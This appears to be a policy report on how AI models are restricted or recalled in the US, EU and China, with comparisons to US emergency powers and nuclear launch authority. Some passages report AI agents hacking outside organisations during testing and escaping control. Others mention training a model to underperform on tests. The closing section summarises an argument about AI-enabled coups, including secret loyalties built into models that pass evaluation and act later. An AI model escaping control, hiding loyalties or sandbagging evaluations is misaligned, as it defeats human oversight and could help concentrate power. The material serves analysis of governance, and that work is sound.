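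On 3 December, officials met representatives of the companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance for the first time, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No penalty has been announced for missing any of these dates.

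### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He said the force would coordinate the federal government's work so that America keeps its lead in AI, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that he said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

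Clayton's mandate to coordinate gives him no authority over companies, but he can bring together the departments that have it, which may matter more in practice. In the spring and summer, developers dealt with the cyber and science offices, Commerce and the Pentagon, which did not always seem to want the same thing. Commerce had a testing agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon was excluding the company as a security risk. A single coordinator could reduce such conflicts and would make it easier to issue a legal order when a company ignores a request.

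Clayton answers to the president. The Senate Intelligence Committee questioned him at his confirmation hearing in July, but that hearing was for the intelligence post. He can consult religious groups and consumers, but he doesn't have to explain to them what he does with their advice.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum dated 13 October. The task force will organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may also have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

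Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Its announced duties do not include pressing developers to delay models. But the office that coordinates AI prosecutions now has direct access to the person who coordinates AI policy, and a company thinking of refusing to delay a model could take that into account even if officials never mentioned it.

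### Whether the secrecy is necessary

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute objects to the whole arrangement. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), he argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies while the government's own power to punish them has few clear limits. He thinks this endangers constitutionally protected speech. An official who can delay a model for unstated reasons could also ask for changes in what it tells users about politics. Conner has the same worry, and notes that the administration had already issued an order against "woke AI". A liberal and a libertarian think tank seldom agree about regulation, so their agreement here suggests that the objection reflects more than a dislike of rules.

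There are serious arguments for case-by-case approval. If a model can break into networks faster than defenders can repair them, a few weeks of restricted access could prevent attacks on hospitals or banks. A rule that takes a year to write will be out of date before it applies. Officials also have a reason to classify their tests, because a published list of the hacking skills that worry them would help attackers, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the published questions. thezvi sympathizes with the need to give defenders a head start and thinks advance review of the most capable models could be right if the government does it well, but he expected the government to do it badly. Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

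These arguments justify much less secrecy than the administration has used. The government could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can object, none of which would help an attacker. Officials could give their evidence to a congressional committee in a closed session and publish a summary once the flaws had been fixed. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted under two weeks, and even a delayed explanation would have let outsiders judge whether the wait had achieved anything.

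A court was unlikely to settle a dispute over GPT-5.6 within 12 days, so any useful appeal would need its own short deadline. But officials had time to write down a reason for requesting the preview, since OpenAI had shown them its plans before the launch and they did not need to act within hours.

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that each unexpected pause pushes developers, businesses and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. If so, a poorly explained delay can itself weaken security by leaving more of the world's users with models that American officials cannot restrict.

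### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress could replace requests with a statute, but the president can veto any bill that limits his discretion, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, while the administration still prefers a light touch. He sees room for a modest law that both could accept. A bill restraining the White House's informal power would probably be the hardest kind to get signed.

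Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate what technology companies did over the previous two years. Their committees could also ask who approved GPT-5.6's customers and on what grounds, and could demand the August framework. Officials may resist, but Congress can also subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their own records of what the government asked of them.

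## Recall by statute: the European Union's AI Act, with China for comparison

The European Union's rules are public, unlike the White House's secret framework for reviewing new models. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one with many different uses, and can fine a company that refuses. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent companies many questions but had not announced a restriction on any model.

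### From an alert to a recall

The Commission, the Union's executive, alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which either reach a defined level of capability or receive that label from the Commission. The companies that put these models on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

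In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the path to a recall has four steps:

1. Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons.
2. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask the provider for documents and other information. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers.
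3. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model or have outside experts do so. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative.
4. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that the provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before each of the last three steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. In the dialogue before step four, a provider facing a recall can offer to fix the problem instead, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

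The Commission doesn't have to take every step. It can ask questions without an alert, and it may not need an evaluation before a recall. Article 93 requires an evaluation, and a "serious and substantiated concern", before the Commission requests measures to reduce a risk. The clause on recalls mentions neither and is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act requires more evidence for the milder measure than for a recall. A court might well reject that reading, since EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

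*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating models, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, including any access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. American officials had tested the same companies' models under voluntary agreements.

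The Commission's recall power is limited because Article 93 only lets it request that a provider recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. Neither article gives the Commission a technical means of switching a model off.

### A flaw found after release

Suppose an American company sells a model across the EU, and hospitals and software firms have built products on it. A researcher then shows that a short prompt makes the model write working attacks on hospital networks. The company says it is working on a fix but keeps selling the model.

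The panel has to examine the finding and write a reasoned alert, which might take a week. The Commission then sends questions. When it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, the answers took about six weeks, but four might be enough in an urgent case. The evaluation comes next. The AI Office consults the Board, the Commission issues a decision specifying the access it wants, and the provider arranges it. The Commission can appoint experts from the scientific panel without advertising for them, but it still has to check their independence and security arrangements. Four weeks would be quick for all this. The provider then normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure.

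On these assumptions, the recall request arrives after eleven weeks, although attackers could use the prompt on the day the researcher published it. Most of the delay comes from the questions and the evaluation, while the hearing takes only two weeks. None of the four articles sets a deadline for the Commission, so the process could take much longer.

The Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Under the implementing regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it can then order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. It can do this before opening formal proceedings and without a prior alert or evaluation.

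However, interim measures require a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The company in the example might not have broken any rule, even though its model was dangerous, if it had tested the model competently and nobody could have foreseen the flaw. The longer it left a known flaw unfixed, the easier it would be to show that it had failed in its duty to reduce the risk. The requirement would therefore be hardest to meet in the first few days, when an order would do the most good.

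The legal basis for interim measures is also open to challenge, because the power to order them comes from the Commission's own regulation and not from any of the articles described here. The regulation relies on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that keeping a model off the market is more than a detail, and is a power that only the Union's legislators could grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it seek a recall, and that an interim measure only brings that decision forward. The argument remains hypothetical, since the Commission has not announced any use of the power.

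Neither route can retrieve weights that the provider has already published.

### What a provider can contest

A provider's rights depend on what action the Commission takes. For measures such as a recall, the safeguards come from an EU regulation on product safety checks, according to a recital (an explanatory clause) in Springlex's online edition of the Act. That regulation requires the authority to state its exact grounds and normally to hear the company before acting. In an emergency the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Anthropic had no comparable guarantee when the US Commerce Department, without publishing a standard, ordered it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

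Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings cite, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted versions if they agree to keep them confidential. The provider has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel, so it might see the evidence against its model without learning whether the panel's members disagreed about it.

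The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also review all other Commission decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. To challenge a "request" under Article 93, a company might have to show that the request counts as a decision. It probably does, since refusing it can lead to a fine.

Challenging the Commission's decision in court does not suspend it. The provider has to persuade a judge to suspend it while the case continues, and the final judgment may take years. If the judge refuses, a recall would last through the commercial life of most models. By the definition used for the other cases, the Commission would then have final authority over that release, even if it eventually lost the case.

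The hospitals in the example would have fewer rights than the company. To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, they would generally have to show that it concerned them directly and individually, which is difficult when thousands of customers are in the same position. If a business that built on a model complains about the model's provider, the implementing regulation requires the Commission to hear the business before closing the case. The regulation gives no equivalent right to a business that wants the model to stay on the market.

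### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It sent them on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, since Borak (2026) had reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

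The requests were headed "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to reply. According to Mondaq, under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The requests were therefore probably binding despite their heading, and Mondaq describes them as binding.

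One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not say which companies received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had not asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether a company was not questioned because it had been open or because it was on good terms with officials, though this approach may be an efficient use of a small staff.

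In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations during testing. The companies had disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* adds that the AI Office was following advice from the scientific panel, which Virkkunen had convened on 9 October.

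Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or announced an evaluation under Article 92 or any measure under Article 93.

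These are awkward first cases for the Act because the models caused the damage during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

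Even if the Commission wins that argument, it might only be able to fine the companies or make them improve their precautions. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all presuppose that someone has put it on the market. Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run or a test, which OpenAI did on its own in September.

### Writing the rules and enforcing them

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models and is responsible for the guidelines and codes of practice that explain how to follow them. Marcelin reports that researchers consider the European AI Board's role advisory and coordinating. The Board must be told about an evaluation beforehand and about any later measures, but it cannot veto them or order the Commission to act.

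The people who draft a rule often understand it best, and the Commission has long investigated and decided competition cases in the same way, subject to court review. But the Commission also wants cooperation from the frontier AI companies it supervises. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describes how it relied on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has proposed talks with the main laboratories about pacing the technology. An official preparing a case against Anthropic might worry about losing the company's cooperation on both access and pacing.

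The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office operational independence, political backing and more technical staff. It puts the office's staff at around 125. Virkkunen said earlier that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Those 40 would have to evaluate models built by companies with far larger technical teams.

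Part of the Commission's answer is outside help. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the scientific panel and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said they had already made companies hand over information, though he would not say what.

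The panel makes the Commission more likely to notice a danger. It is less useful as a check on the Commission itself, which selects the panel's members for two-year terms and can ignore an alert. Article 90 does not require the Commission to explain publicly why it took no action.

The Commission answers politically to the European Parliament, which can dismiss it with a two-thirds vote. But the Parliament must remove all the commissioners together, so it is unlikely to use this power over one model. It can more easily question Virkkunen, and its members have done so. Both are ordinary ways to hold the Commission to account for slow-moving policy, but the Court is the only outside body that could realistically undo a recall in time to matter.

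### Models on servers abroad

The Commission can fine a foreign company that sells in the Union and, in principle, keep its model off the European market. It has much less influence over a model that the company doesn't offer there. This became a problem with Anthropic's Mythos, which EU officials took months to test after the US export controls. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Article 92 entitles the Commission to request access, but if the US government forbids a company to grant it, the company has to break either US or EU law.

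Virkkunen had said that access to models would become mandatory in August. That is true of the company's duty under EU law, but it doesn't resolve a conflict with American law. The EU official also acknowledged that the Union might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. However, Brussels has imposed billions of dollars in fines on American firms under other laws, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

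The size of the fines may also limit the Commission, because refusing to withdraw a model and paying the fine can be cheaper than complying. The largest single fine is 3% of a year's worldwide turnover. If a provider earns a fraction *s* of its turnover in the Union, and the model accounts for all its sales, a withdrawal costs more than that fine once it lasts longer than 0.03/*s* years. For a provider with a fifth of its sales in the Union, that is 0.15 years, or about 55 days.

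This calculation leaves out profit margins, lost trust and the chance that the Commission would fine the company again if it kept refusing. Article 101 refers to "periodic penalty payments", which could deter refusal by making each day of it more expensive, but it does not set a rate or expressly grant the power to impose them. Most large companies would probably obey, if only to keep operating in Europe. Obeying is also cheaper than the maximum fine, at least for a short recall.

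### China's registration system

A company usually needs the state's approval before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the public in mainland China. The basic rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment and registration for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can apply that description to almost any popular chatbot. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt.

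The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides who may register. A company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which examines the application before the national office does. The written test is more exact than anything in the AI Act. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company puts at least 1,000 sample questions to its model, which must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. The last limit is unusual because a model can fail by being too cautious.

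The regulator said it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total has grown since. It publishes the names of the services it accepts, but no comparable list of those it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them. A model can fail because it misses the numerical requirements or because of the content it generates. The Interim Measures prohibit content that incites subversion or damages national unity and the country's image, and officials decide what those phrases cover.

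The Chinese state can also order a service to suspend operations after release, and it can block foreign services that break the rules. This gives China more direct control over models hosted abroad than the Commission has, but it requires a national system for filtering the internet.

Formally, a company that disagrees with an official decision in China can ask for an administrative review, normally within 60 days, or sue, normally within six months. But the rules call registration a filing, not a licence, so the regulator could argue that it has made no decision to appeal against. If the national office made the decision, it also conducts the review. The company could then go to court, but Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the regulator is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, under a second name. No prominent case of a developer suing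 over a refused registration has become public. A developer that sued would still need the regulator's approval for its next model, as Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's goodwill in June.

A Chinese company can therefore learn fairly precisely what the test requires and still have nobody independent to turn to if the regulator applies it unfairly. A provider in Europe has vaguer rules about what justifies a recall, but it can challenge the Commission before judges the Commission does not appoint or dismiss.

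## Emergency powers and nuclear launch authority in the United States

A check that seems sound when it is created, like a European developer's right to go to court, can later fail for reasons nobody planned. The United States has two older examples. Congress gave itself the power to end any national emergency by vote, but lost that power in a Supreme Court case about immigration. The armed forces require two people to act together at every step of a nuclear launch below the president, who decides alone. In both areas, the last obstacle to a bad order may be an official who refuses to carry it out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could make such officials unnecessary.

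### How Congress lost its veto

A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, according to Little, writing for the History Channel. One was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Senator Frank Church compared the powers these emergencies gave the president to "a loaded gun lying around the house", according to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*.

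The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four. Under the Act, a president must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless he renews it. He doesn't need Congress's approval, and no law defines an emergency, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Congress instead kept a legislative veto, which let the two houses end an emergency by simple majorities without the president's signature.

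The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to reverse the decision. The Court held that such a vote was lawmaking, which requires both houses and a chance for the president to veto. Congress's check on emergencies involved both houses but bypassed the president, so it was unconstitutional too. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions. He thought it left Congress to choose between denying the government powers it needed and granting them with no means of control.

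In 1985, Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that it can end an emergency only by joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every senator votes, 34 can sustain the veto and keep the emergency in force, even if the other 66 and the entire House vote to end it.

The clearest test of the new rule came in 2019, after Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and he vetoed the resolution. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* (2026), a Russian account of his emergency declarations, reports that Congress did not reach the two thirds it needed to override him. The House voted 248 to 181, 38 votes short. Congress passed a second resolution that September, and he vetoed that too. The Senate's vote to override was 53 to 36, seven votes short. Majorities of both houses,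 including some Republicans, had voted twice in a year to end the emergency, but it lasted until Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president.

### Why emergencies last

The Preamble's undated *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number of emergencies in force at 48, though that number changes. In August 2026 Trump declared an emergency over threats to the power grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He has declared 23 emergencies, more than any other president, according to Kommersant.

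The oldest national emergency still in force was declared on 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (June 2026) lists its latest renewal as November 2025. It also shows that presidents have followed the Act loosely. No president appears to have ended or renewed a second Iran emergency, declared in 1980. A third, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late.

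Most of the early entries on the list impose sanctions on foreign governments or armed groups. Many of these had wide support, so the 48 emergencies should not all be counted as abuses, but they show that the yearly expiry date seldom makes anyone reconsider. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that Trump renewed, for a 25th year, the emergency George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under Bush, said of a related sanctions order that nobody had decided it should be permanent, but letting it lapse was "unthinkable". The Act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end an emergency, which continues if they do nothing. Truthout overstates this requirement when it says Congress is supposed to renew emergencies every six months.

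The more worrying change is in domestic policy. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that, excluding orders that used the main sanctions statute, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any earlier president did in four or eight years. This is a rough measure, because the count comes from Diamond's employer and includes any order containing the word "emergency". Diamond's example of the energy emergency is more persuasive. Trump declared it because the country supposedly produced too little energy, and agencies used it to keep coal plants open while the administration obstructed wind farms.

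Courts often treat the decision to declare an emergency as a political question that judges should not answer. According to Diamond, a declaration is the only meaningful condition for using nearly a hundred statutory powers. If a judge will not review the declaration, there is little else to review when the executive uses those powers. The executive can also issue some drastic orders without declaring an emergency, as the Commerce Department did when it acted against Fable 5 under export-control law.

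The New Republic describes bipartisan proposals to end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress approves it. Emergencies would then end, rather than continue, if Congress did nothing. To extend one, a president would need majorities in both houses instead of just a third of one house. Such a law would be hard to get past a president who would lose power under it. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, whose work Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), think reform needs both new legislation and judges who defer less to the president.

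### The tariff ruling of 2026

Judges did stop one use of emergency powers, President Trump's 2025 tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions involving foreign property. No president had used it to impose tariffs until February 2025, when Trump announced them on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. In April he announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, citing the trade deficit. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

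On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority also thought that Congress must grant such a consequential power clearly, even in an emergency statute. The Court did not decide whether the drug trade or the deficit was an emergency, so the ruling does little to stop dubious declarations. It also left intact the president's power under the statute to prohibit transactions, which would be more useful than a tariff in a dispute over an AI model.

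Trump ended the tariffs, so this check worked, but it took 384 days from his first announcement and 324 from the second. Lower courts had ruled against him in 2025, but they paused their decisions while the government appealed, and importers kept paying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The Cato Institute, which opposed the tariffs, estimates that they cost the average household $1,000 in 2025. The Supreme Court did not decide the question of refunds.

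After the ruling, the president promptly imposed new tariffs under another statute, the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary charge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. His own lawyers had told an appeals court that this provision had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The ruling did narrow his power, since the new tariffs had a ceiling and an end date, but it did not return the decision to Congress.

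The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days. If a legal challenge to them had taken as long as the tariff case, the court would have ruled about a year after the controls ended.

Justice Neil Gorsuch connected the case to the problem *Chadha* had created. He warned that if courts read broad powers into vague statutes, Congress may find it almost impossible to take them back. Congress can grant a power unintentionally by majority vote, but it needs two thirds of each house to take the power back if the president vetoes the repeal.

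### How a president orders a nuclear launch

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the US military planned to use a third atomic bomb. According to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), Harry Truman told commanders not to use it without his explicit approval. In 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

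The president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of Congress or his military advisers, but the legal basis for this power is less settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. If the power rests only on policy, Congress can probably change it.

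The details of a launch are secret, but former officials and launch officers have described the outline:

1. If sensors detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military commanders. He can also start the process himself.
2. He chooses from prepared war plans. A military aide carries a summary of them in a briefcase known as the football.
3. An officer at a military command centre reads out a challenge code. The president replies with the matching code from a card he carries, called the biscuit.
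4. The command centre sends a coded order to the launch crews.
5. Each crew checks the order against codes locked in its safe. In a missile control centre, two officers must then turn their keys together.

The codes establish that the order came from the president, but nobody in the sequence has the job of deciding whether he is sane. The requirement for two people mainly protects against a launch he did not order, and is a much weaker protection against the president himself. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained that five crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles and that any two of them can launch the whole squadron, so three crews could refuse without stopping any of the missiles.

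### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to serve on a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force, which held that a launch officer did not need to know, took him off the course and eventually discharged him.

The Air Force had a point, because a crew in an underground capsule cannot judge a crisis, and an enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought crews would debate their orders. Hering's question, however, was about the whole system, and nobody gave him a good answer. The armed forces screened him for mental stability before trusting him with a key, but no one screened the president in the same way.

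A year later, in Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out an unusual order from the president, including a nuclear launch. Schlesinger was worried about Nixon's drinking and state of mind. The instruction had no clear legal basis, and Nixon resigned before anyone had to test it.

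Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* that in January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to include him if a launch order came. Milley later told Congress he was part of the "chain of communication", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). As chairman, he could advise the president but had no authority to block an order.

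Both men may have made the country safer for a few weeks. But they also put themselves between an elected president and his forces without telling the public, and neither could have lawfully enforced the arrangement. Anyone frightened that one person can launch the weapons should also worry that an unelected official can privately change who has to agree.

### The Senate hearing of 2017

On 14 November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's nuclear authority, which the Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* noted at the time. It was the first such hearing in Congress in about four decades and came soon after Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury".

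Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, testified that officers must refuse an illegal order. He said that if he had doubts about an order's legality, he would have told the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that if a commander refused, the president could tell the defence secretary to order the commander to act, and could replace either of them if that failed. A refusal would therefore delay a determined president, perhaps long enough for the cabinet or Congress to learn what was happening, but might not stop him.

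Kehler's safeguard is also limited because the duty to refuse covers only unlawful orders, so it does not apply to a lawful order that is a terrible mistake. Military lawyers review the standard war plans in advance, which gives an officer who receives one of those plans some reason to presume that it is lawful.

### Whether a second person should have to agree

The main argument for letting the president decide alone is the lack of time. A missile from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After officers have confirmed the warning and briefed the president, he may have less than ten minutes left to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, adds that sole authority was meant to prevent launches by rogue commanders or by mistake.

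The argument about limited time applies to retaliation, but it does not explain why a president should be able to start a nuclear war alone when no attack is under way. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at the same 2017 hearing, distinguished between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. When the president wakes the military, there is usually time to ask someone else.

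Several proposals would use that time:

- Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who later co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed banning a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one.
- The law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts proposed that the defence secretary confirm that an order is genuine and the attorney general confirm that it is legal.
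- Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter suggested requiring agreement from the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House.

These proposals differ in how independent the second person would be, because a president can dismiss a defence secretary or an attorney general but not the Speaker of the House.

Requiring a second person's consent to a nuclear launch would reduce the risk of an unjustified strike but add a risk that the country fails to retaliate against a real attack. Suppose the second person would approve 20 per cent of unjustified strikes, and would be unreachable or wrongly refuse in 5 per cent of real attacks. The rule would then prevent four in five unjustified strikes and block one in twenty justified responses. An enemy might try to make retaliation less likely by killing the second person first. If the president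 can appoint someone compliant during the crisis, the rule would prevent almost no unjustified strikes.

Limiting the rule to first strikes avoids most of its disadvantage, because *c* then matters much less. Opponents reply that America's allies rely partly on its threat to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war, and that an enemy might doubt a threat that depends on Congress. The distinction between a first strike and a response is also unclear when a president believes an attack is about to begin. These objections are serious against requiring a declaration of war, but weaker against requiring a telephone call to the Speaker.

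Congress may lack the constitutional power to impose either rule. Courts have been reluctant to settle wartime disputes between Congress and the president, according to *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* (2017), a Congressional Research Service text reposted by the blog mplgovinfo. A president who ignored either rule could therefore expect no court ruling before the missiles landed, and possibly none afterwards.

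### When officials refuse

Emergency powers also depend on people willing to use them. In June 2020 Trump considered invoking the Insurrection Act, which would have let him send active-duty troops against protesters. Mark Esper, his defence secretary, publicly opposed this. Trump did not invoke the Act, though Esper's opposition may not have been the deciding factor. Trump dismissed him that November.

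The episode suggests that refusal can restrain a president, but less effectively over time. An official who objects in public makes an order politically riskier and gives others a reason to hesitate. But the president can replace that official with someone less likely to object, and ambitious successors will notice what happened. An official can also just as easily use refusal to obstruct a lawful policy he dislikes.

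Refusal by subordinates still matters because large abuses of power need many people to carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The plotters had tanks, but the commanders balked, and the coup collapsed within three days.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think sufficiently advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its tests, then act on that loyalty after an army had adopted it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons better than anyone who might resist.

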